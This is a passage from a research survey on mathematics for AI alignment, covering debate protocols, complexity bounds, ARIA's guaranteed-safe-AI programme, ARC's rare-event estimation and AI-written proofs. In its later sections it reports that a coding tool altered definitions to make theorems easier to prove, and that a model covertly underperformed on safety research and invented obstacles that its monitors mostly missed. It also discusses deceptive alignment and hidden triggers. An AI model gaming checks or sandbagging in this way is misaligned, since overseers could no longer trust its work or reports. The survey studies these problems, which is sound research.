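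The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others. Three researchers who became co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each claim's overall probability instead.

### Experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate with a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

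Experiments with human judges have mostly used questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not help judges who could read the story only briefly. In 2023 Michael and colleagues used human debaters and did not let the judges read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael's team attributed the difference from the 2022 result to longer debates, a larger gap between what judges and debaters knew, and the judges' freedom to ask questions.

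Debates between language models can also help judges answer questions correctly. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about a story they had not read. They got 88% right after a debate between models and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* then found that training models to win made model judges more accurate, as supporters of debate had hoped.

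These are level 3 results for plain debate, with models much weaker than today's. The judges lacked information, and a well-chosen quotation from the story could often supply it. A judge overseeing a stronger AI system may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Story questions also give a dishonest debater little chance to use an argument whose flaw is too hard to find, so these results cannot show whether the newer protocols solve that problem.

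### The cost of agreement

Complexity theorists can also prove that a task must be expensive. Aran Nayebi models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some artificial. They exchange messages until they probably agree on M objectives to within a small error ε. Nayebi proved that in the worst case this takes at least about

MN² log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

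Nayebi's conclusion that aligning AI with all human values is intractable does not follow from the formula alone. With two agents, ten objectives and an error of 0.001, the formula gives about 400 bits, ignoring constants. With a million objectives, it gives about 40 million bits, or five megabytes. The number of bits becomes impossibly large only if the number of separate objectives is astronomical, as in Nayebi's extreme example, where every state of the world needs its own objective.

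Under further assumptions, the resources needed also grow with D, the number of states of the world that the objectives might need to distinguish. A hundred yes-or-no facts give about 10³⁰ states. If the agents have limited computing power and learn from samples, the resources needed can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large worlds.

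The bound does support the weaker conclusion that no feasible amount of training can guarantee good behaviour in every state for every possible objective. It does not show that a particular agent will reach the states its training missed or would gain anything there. Human objectives may also be far easier than the worst case. For example, "leave the off-switch working" treats most of the 10³⁰ states alike.

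One reply to Nayebi is that language models may already learn most of what they need to know about human values from ordinary text, so developers only have to direct them to that knowledge. Nayebi answers that models need the same number of bits whether those come from text or from later training. That is correct, but bits are easy to get from text. Thirty trillion tokens contain about 10¹⁵ bits, millions of times more than the 40 million in the example above.

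Nayebi recommends giving AI systems a small set of objectives and proposes such a set for corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. In strict order of priority, the agent must defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Nayebi proved that the best policy under this ordering never sacrifices any of the first four for better task performance.

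A critic objected that an agent unsure about the future would consider only its first priority, because some action would nearly always serve that priority slightly better. Nayebi replied that the first four priorities apply only to the agent's next action and require no long-range prediction. The critic accepted this but doubted that developers could train a real system to be so short-sighted.

### The Alignment Trap

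*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues on five grounds that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. One is a theorem that the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, so training will almost never find them.

A network with one weight is a counterexample. Suppose it receives an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs wx, or zero if wx is negative, and only outputs above 1 are unsafe. Every weight below 0.5 keeps the output below 0.5, well within the safe range, and these weights fill a whole interval. Yao assumes in the proof that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but also states that the safety margin changes continuously, which means that a network with some margin must stay safe under small enough changes.

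Yao's own simulation also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. If the set of such policies had zero volume, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. Yao's arguments that training cannot find a safe policy and that no finite dataset is enough to learn one also depend on the zero-volume claim.

The theorem about checking is sounder. Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that is safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values. Checking the policy is therefore as hard as recognising formulas that are always true. This problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P equals NP. But developers need to check particular systems, and they can choose designs that make proofs easier.

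The theorem applies only if the acceptable failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, for inputs of m bits. Yao expects society to demand a rate of one in a billion, which is below that limit only when m is 29 or less. A computer could test every input of that length, since there are at most 537 million. For longer inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion.

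Yao answers such objections by arguing that a capable system with bad aims would look for the rare inputs that cause failures, so average failure rates are falsely reassuring. Random testing does have this weakness. But if a checker cannot find those inputs efficiently, an AI system cannot either, unless it has some advantage such as knowing a secret trigger. Yao's separate argument about triggers hidden by cryptography is therefore more relevant to a deceptive system than the coNP result is.

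Another theorem concludes that safe policies are extremely rare, but it assumes that only one of all possible functions is safe. The same count would make clock arithmetic look impossible to learn, because only one of the 113¹²⁷⁶⁹ possible addition tables for a 113-hour clock is correct. Small transformers learn it anyway. Yao gives only an informal argument for the claim that training for capability works against safety.

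### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. One of the best-known assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was proposed in 1999 and turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of values for n yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a given value. The hypothesis stated that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

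Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, as n log log n/√(log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which also has a proof in Lean. A stronger version of the hypothesis fails too. Results that assumed either version may still be true, but they need new proofs.

The debate theorems do not depend on the hypothesis. Most describe protocols and how much work they take, and the conditions for prover-estimator debate concern how an argument divides into parts. Nayebi's lower bounds are on the number of messages and samples, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not affect them.

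Yao's proof that checking is coNP-complete does not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis either. But Yao also claims that checking time grows exponentially, which coNP-completeness does not imply. The hypothesis would have supported this claim for the policies Yao builds from formulas, but the new method checks them in time that grows more slowly than any exponential in the formula's length. A polynomial-time method would still require P to equal NP, which remains an open question.

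The refutation does not make checking easier in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving such problems.

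## Proofs and estimates about one particular system

Checking every possible AI system may be infeasible, but a developer usually needs to check only one. Tests cover only the inputs people try, so a billion tests will probably miss a failure that happens once in a trillion uses. Researchers can also use what they know about how the system is built to prove that it stays within some limit, or to estimate from its weights how often it will fail.

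### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, made the case for proof at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. AI systems can exploit situations beyond human experience, so Dalrymple considered testing too unreliable to certify them. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods. In 2024, Dalrymple and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts:

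- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a formal specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose a robot works on a walkway that ends in a drop. In the world model, it moves one step away from the edge with probability 2/3 each second and one step towards it with probability 1/3. The specification requires the chance of ever reaching the edge to be below one in a million. To prove this, give the robot a danger score of 2^(−d) when it is d steps from the edge. Its average score a second later is

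(2/3) × 2^(−(d+1)) + (1/3) × 2^(−(d−1)) = 2^(−d),

so the score does not rise on average. The score is 1 at the edge, so the chance of ever getting there cannot exceed the starting score. For a robot that starts 20 steps away, that is about 0.00000095, which meets the specification.

Mathematicians call a score of this kind a supermartingale certificate. Finding one can be very hard, but the verifier only has to check that the score never rises on average. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann wants AI systems to search for certificates and a small, trusted program to check them. The AI systems don't have to be trusted, just as the prover doesn't in an interactive proof.

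### What proofs can cover

Engineers can also prove facts about a neural network itself. For example, one simple network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Bounding the two terms separately shows only that the output lies between −0.5 and 1. Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5, because the output is x below that point and 0.5 above it.

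Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases a proof must check, so 50 of them could give about 10¹⁵ cases. Better algorithms avoid most of this work, and Dalrymple reported that formal methods had begun to apply to systems with more than 100 million parameters. But proofs about large networks usually cover narrow properties, for example that tiny changes to one picture will not change the label the network gives it.

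In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove a broader property, a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The networks worked mainly by attending to larger numbers and copying them. A proof that uses this mechanism can cover many inputs at once by checking their worst case, so the computation it needs scales roughly with 64³, or about 262,000.

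Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network works, and a more faithful account of this gave tighter bounds on accuracy. This level 2 result also gives interpretability researchers a way to measure how good an explanation is.

The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors with no pattern that a proof could use. If an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects that each add or subtract 0.01, they would typically add up to about 1, because most of them cancel. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show that they cancel.

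### The physical world and human intentions

A proof about the robot is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. If a wet floor makes the robot move towards the edge 40% of the time instead of a third, its chance of eventually falling is about one in 3,300, roughly 300 times the proved limit.

Designers can protect against this by proving the limit for a range of world models. The score (2/3)^d does not rise on average for any chance of up to 40%, so a robot that starts at least 35 steps from the edge meets the specification on a wet floor too. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to express this kind of uncertainty, and also proposes monitors that compare events with the world model's predictions and backup controllers that can take over. These measures help with known kinds of error, but nobody can list everything that a model of a city or an economy leaves out.

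Human intentions are even harder to specify. For example, the robot could satisfy its specification by standing still in front of the emergency exit. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and asking the people affected which risks they accept. Someone would still have to define harm in terms of the world model.

Dalrymple conceded that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible. The proposed alternative is for people to use a general AI to write specifications and solutions for particular tasks, then verify the solutions. This works for a power grid controller, where engineers can specify the safe voltages, but it is much less useful to someone asking a chatbot for advice.

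### ARIA's programme

ARIA committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its organisers set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid or designing clinical trials, under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's work against a specification.

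The theory came first. In its notice to applicants, *Safeguarded AI*, Innovate UK offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects. Several concern certificates like the robot's danger score, one is Kosoy's work on learning theory, and another applies computational mechanics to world models.

Many of the others use category theory, which studies how things connect and what remains true when they are joined. For example, one team might prove that a battery supplies 11 to 13 volts, and another that a motor is safe between 10 and 14 volts. Together, the two results prove that the motor is safe on that battery. But if the motor heats the battery and changes its voltage, each proof may depend on the other, which could make the argument circular. Engineers need general rules for when guarantees about parts combine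 into a guarantee about the whole.

They also need to join models of different kinds, such as a computer program, a chemical reaction and a crowd of people. Ammann calls using category theory for this a bet. Circuits, programs and many probabilistic models are all diagrams of objects and connections, so one language might describe them all. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

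The programme changed course in late 2025. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning part and put the money into software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann says the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA added that events had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. It then dropped a planned call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

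ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. In an earlier US military research programme, a formally verified operating-system kernel withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. In August 2026 ARIA moved the research area that Dalrymple had defined into a broader one, Trust Everything, Everywhere, without affecting active funding.

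One of the earlier application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The proof tools are still under development. Quinn Dougherty replied to a request for problems from Kumar (2025) in *contributing to an open problems list*, arguing that researchers should build gatekeepers for toy problems and try to break them.

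ARIA has therefore moved from putting guarantees around advanced AI towards using AI to verify other systems. Secure software would limit the damage a misaligned AI could do, but proofs about that software would not show whether a particular model is misaligned.

### Independent until there is a reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US non-profit, aims for estimates instead of proofs. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to. Unlike a correct proof, such an estimate can be overturned by a new reason. The advantage is that researchers can assume that patternless errors mostly cancel.

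The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Estimating the average score from 1,000 random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03. Treating the scores as independent coin flips gives an estimate of zero, which is wrong by only a few hundred-thousandths. Mathematicians could make this guess long before anyone proved that the average tends to zero. The stronger claim that the totals of these scores stay nearly as small as those of coin flips is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed.

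The same reasoning works for a neural network. Suppose a neuron's input x follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron applies a ReLU. Half the time the output is zero, and otherwise it is x:

- its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40;
- its mean square is half that of x, or 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.40², or about 0.34.

If the next layer adds two such outputs, the total has a mean of 0.80. Treating them as independent gives a variance of 0.68. Suppose someone then notices that the second neuron receives −x. The two neurons are never both active, so their outputs have a covariance of −0.16, and the corrected variance is about 0.36.

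Even the correct mean and variance can give a poor estimate of a rare event's probability. The total in this example is the absolute value of x, which exceeds 3 with probability 0.0027. A bell curve with the same mean and variance gives about 0.00013, roughly 20 times too low. ARC therefore also tracks higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve.

### Estimating rare outputs

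*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (ARC, 2024) tests several ways to estimate how often a model would produce a particular unlikely token. The experiments used small transformers with up to four layers and eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text.

One approach, importance sampling, picks inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for this. If a tester makes a trigger word 1,000 times more common, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates. One such method splits each recording into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand recordings give a million combinations.

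Importance sampling had the lowest error. On one model, the average error score was 6.5 for always guessing the same probability, 3.8 for the better extrapolation method and 2.2 for the better form of importance sampling. On another, the scores were 6.9, 4.9 and 3.2. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, notes that the methods based on internal activity still beat plain sampling.

Both approaches have weaknesses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling often finds no trigger at all for the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero. The other approach recombines parts that are uncorrelated but may not be independent, which mainly leads to overestimates. The 2026 paper instead reaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. If each of four stages has a chance of one in 100 given the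 one before, the whole event has a chance of one in 100 million.

### Competing with plain sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself a clearer target, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) call the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. They conjecture that, for any type of network, some algorithm can use the weights and a short explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined precisely but uses to mean that the algorithm never assumes unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

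Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a chance of one in 10¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately with roughly a million runs. In a real network, an explanation that identifies such conditions might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. ARC wants an algorithm to use the explanation, whereas most interpretability researchers want people to understand the network.

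The first successes were on random mathematical problems. One problem is to estimate what fraction of space lies on the correct side of every plane, when several are placed at random through a point. With ten planes, treating them as independent gives 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) refines this estimate by adding the planes one at a time to a polynomial approximation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to counting the solutions of random logic problems.

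Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then studied simple neural networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm computes the cumulants of each layer in turn, starting from those of the input, without running the network on any input. They proved that for networks of width n and fixed depth, it can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and very wide networks (level 1).

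Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on ReLU networks of width 256. Using the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The operation counts also overstate the method's practical advantage, since the paper acknowledges that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

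The most relevant result for safety concerns rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 runs, the algorithm estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000, with a typical error below 30%. Plain sampling with the same compute would produce no such event about 99% of the time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders in May 2026 with *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd, which ran the contest, allowed any method. The first phase used networks 32 layers deep and 256 wide. One contestant, jamesrahenry, reports that well-designed sampling beat pure formulas there, and that even a perfect version of the standard formula would have come only about fifth. Formulas did better on wider, shallower networks. A second-phase entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*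 (2026), combined the two, with three quarters of the weight on a formula and one quarter on sampling. The case for abandoning sampling is therefore still unproven at depths closer to those of real models.

### What success would detect

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. More tests may not expose such a model, because it can behave well in all of them. An estimate calculated from the weights does not depend on tricking the model into misbehaving, so the Alignment Research Center hopes good estimates could catch deceptive alignment during training, even if the model's behaviour looked harmless on every training input.

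Some triggers are also impossible for testers to produce. Neyman and colleagues consider a model that behaves catastrophically when its input contains the factors of a famous 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Researchers might still be able to tell from the model's weights how it would respond to that input.

Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimate. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs may never occur during ordinary training, so ordinary training can't correct it. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used only estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

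All the results so far depend on the weights being random or nearly random. Training creates specific patterns among neurons that a short list of cumulants can miss. ARC plans to follow training and update its explanation at every step, and would accept using as much compute as training itself. In 2025 it made partial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. ARC says in its overview that its researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

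Watching training is also ARC's answer to an objection from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid a behaviour in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had recorded how the behaviour developed might still be able to explain it.

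Estimation still requires a specification. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, ARC needs a program that recognises catastrophic outputs and a description of the inputs the model will meet. Neyman and colleagues accept that a model smarter than this program could fool it. They propose detecting when an output looks good for an unusual reason, but nobody has turned that idea into a precise conjecture. ARC's leaders think the organisation has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

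## Using AI to do the mathematics of alignment

ARC's leaders expect AI to make their researchers obsolete, and AI can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

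### Would cheap proofs favour safety?

In May 2026, one advocate of theoretical work predicted that by early 2027 an AI model would prove almost any precisely stated theorem more efficiently than nearly any human expert. Forecasters at the time expected AI to take over coding around June 2028 and to surpass human AI researchers around December 2028. If these predictions are right, there would be a period when proofs were easy to produce but people still did much of the work of making AI more capable. Safety researchers could use that time to verify and understand models faster than developers improved them. Easy proofs would help most if alignment turns out to be hard, because that is when guarantees are most valuable.

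On this view, the main shortage is of tools and institutions to turn vague safety questions into exact statements, feed them to AI systems and use the results. Almost nobody was building tools that could use $100 million of computing time to produce useful safety mathematics. A rough estimate by an AI model put total investment in the relevant organisations at $105 million to $145 million, more than half of which was ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

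A second argument, from September 2026, is that training AI to do mathematics should help alignment more than capabilities. Developers make AI more capable mainly with more computing power, better data and many small experiments, and the mathematics they need is often at undergraduate level. Much alignment theory is stuck for lack of mathematical skill, because it needs new ways to prove things about unknown agents in very general settings. Training AI to write code or run machine-learning experiments, by contrast, should help capabilities more. The argument holds only if people use the mathematical ability for alignment.

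Both arguments depend on how reliably AI can prove what people ask it to. Famous successes are a poor guide because reports of them did not disclose how many problems the AI had attempted, as *OEIS Open* (2026) pointed out in August. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantive use of AI, counted 717 named open problems in those papers, of which 103 were still open and 93 only partly solved. The review has the same limitation, because researchers have little reason to write a paper about an attempt that made no progress.

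A fixed list of problems gives a better estimate. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI set-ups on open questions from the foundations of theoretical science. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14.0% of the questions judged solved. The full-size open models scored between 5.5% and 6.7%.

Unreleased models may be well ahead of public ones. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a set of open problems whose creators thought no public model could solve them. GPT-6 Astra spent two hours on each problem, and none of its answers passed both an automatic checker and an AI judge. OpenAI's internal models then proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, and the creators accepted 10 as genuine.

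A system that settles one open problem in seven would be very productive, but it is not yet the tool that the May prediction described. The prediction also depends on AI improving at mathematics well before it improves at AI research, but the two abilities may improve together. The loss of OpenAI's models has been falling faster since early 2026, so capabilities have improved while proofs became easier to produce. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are also general models. A developer who trains one to prove theorems usually wants it to write code too, and its users get both abilities.

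The claim that advancing capabilities takes little mathematics is better supported for the past than for the future. muP is already one theory of training that can make large models cheaper to build. If AI makes mathematics easier to do, more theories like it could follow.

### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

A system that could prove any stated theorem might still be unable to find the right definitions, and many alignment researchers think they lack good definitions. Kosoy is still looking for a definition of an aligned agent, and an AI can't prove theorems about aligned agents until someone has one.

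An AI that was brilliant at proofs but poor at concepts would be hard to identify, because it would still solve problem after problem. People would notice the weakness only when the AI failed on questions that human mathematicians later resolved with a new idea. Existing tests do not measure this weakness. Mathematicians who test AI on solved but unpublished problems have limited themselves to proofs, because they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. AI companies also have a reason to aim at famous conjectures, because success is easy to recognise, whereas somebody would have to study a new branch of mathematics at length to find out whether it was any good.

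Defenders of the September argument doubt that alignment needs a new branch of mathematics. Probability, logic, random matrix theory and the standard models of agents may be enough to express the problems and their solutions. The hard part would then be choosing simplified models that behave like real networks and knowing which of their features still matter at full size, which requires experiments as well as proofs. The history of singular learning theory supports this view, since its central theorems existed long before anyone could say how far they applied to trained networks.

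Cheap proofs can also help people to find definitions, by showing quickly what a proposed definition implies. One example comes from the programs that read each other's code. In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove, in at most k symbols, "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". It sounds like a cautious but reasonable player, and they wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against everyone:

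1. In logic, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
2. A proof that DIMCID will defect therefore also yields a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect".
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So if "DIMCID defects" has a short enough proof, it is true.
4. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, "DIMCID defects" then has such a proof.

The proof takes only a few lines and does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. It showed that the definition failed to capture what its inventors meant. The result also settled a published open problem, because FairBot can never prove that DIMCID will cooperate, so the two defect against each other.

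The example shows how proofs rule out bad definitions, but not where better ones come from. How much this matters depends on the problem. Programmers can often state exactly what a piece of software should do, so making proofs easier to produce could make secure software much more common. Breaking a neural network into meaningful parts is harder to define precisely, but researchers have candidate definitions to test. Nobody has a definition worth testing for some of the deepest questions, such as whether different starting points in ethics would lead a mind to the same values.

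### What AI has contributed so far

AI systems have already written many research problems in AI safety. For his survey of mathematics for AI safety, Lionel Levine had Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers, summarise their results and techniques, and draft each section. In July 2026 a later model, Claude Fable, wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight. Levine then asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was really open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the starting list for the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository. In a launch note, Levine describes the generated material as eight research agendas and invites mathematicians to improve it.

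The audit's most useful result was a correction to Critch's 2019 bounded version of Löb's theorem. While examining an early form of MAIS-01, Sol found that a step in the theorem's proof was invalid and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on 28 July.

Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean for one fully specified proof system. Critch's argument assumed that such a system can confirm a proof of ℓ symbols with an internal proof whose length grows in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, so doubling ℓ can multiply the length by about 65,000. This bound is still enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length grows like a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough.

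This one step took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. The team recorded changes to that part of the code on only five days. Few mathematicians would have written out such a proof by hand to replace an assumption most readers were willing to grant. But the theorem still doesn't specify how large k must be, which MAIS-01 requires.

The project also shows the limits of the method. The project produced results for 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on the open question about short proofs of consistency, which the agents did not answer. Duclaux and colleagues say they did not use AI to propose hypotheses, interpret the results or set the research direction.

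Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and records verdicts on proposed solutions to MAIS problems. Such checking is useful in this field because even capable researchers have made mistakes on questions where intuition is unreliable. The proof of bounded Löb had a gap, the description of DIMCID was wrong, and the main theorem in an early version of prover-estimator debate failed because of a faulty definition.

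These are level 1 results about idealised programs. AI has found an error, filled in a very long proof and written down many questions, but none of this yet bears on a trained network's goals or its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### What a checked proof does not settle

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think. Suppose an AI defines a "safe" system as one whose probability of causing harm is below zero. No system meets this definition, so "every safe system obeys its operators" is vacuously true, like DIMCID's conditional, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

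The Manifund funding proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. No tool checks definitions as dependably as Lean checks proofs.

The Manifund project would keep theorem statements separate from their proofs. A person would read a short file containing the definitions, the theorem and a few sanity checks, such as a proof that at least one system is safe and at least one is not. AI could then write the proof in another file, and a program called Comparator would confirm that it proves exactly the theorem the person read. This would also let a sponsor automatically pay a bounty for any proof that passes. The proposal also suggests testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formal statements.

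This works when the statement is much shorter than the proof. In the work of Duclaux and colleagues, everything depends on ten definitions of their own and an existing library of logic, so a sceptic can skip most of the 159,000 lines. A guarantee about an AI system in the physical world would be harder to check, because its statement has to include a model of the system's surroundings. A model of a power grid or a hospital might run to thousands of pages, and mistakes in it could go unnoticed, just as they do in ordinary software.

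A correct and faithful theorem may still be unimportant. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts open problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions, because no automatic measure exists. Judging safety problems is harder, since a beautiful result may have no bearing on any system that people build. Sol's audit required only plausible relevance. If AI can write 200 pages of problems in a night, human judgement about which ones to pursue becomes the scarce resource.

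People also need to know whether the AI is trying. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles in safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The company's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

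Lean offers no protection here, because it can reject a false proof but has nothing to check when a model reports that it found no proof. Losing more than a third of the output on safety work would cancel part of the benefit expected from making proofs easier to produce, and researchers might conclude that a promising approach does not work.

The finding may not carry over to mathematics. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, were likely to raise them. A question about the length of proofs gives a model little reason for such doubts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which audited the MAIS problems, showed essentially no gap. Researchers can also present many of these problems as ordinary mathematics, without mentioning safety, and compare the results with those from the original wording. That is harder for work on monitoring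 or deception, where the task itself makes the purpose obvious.
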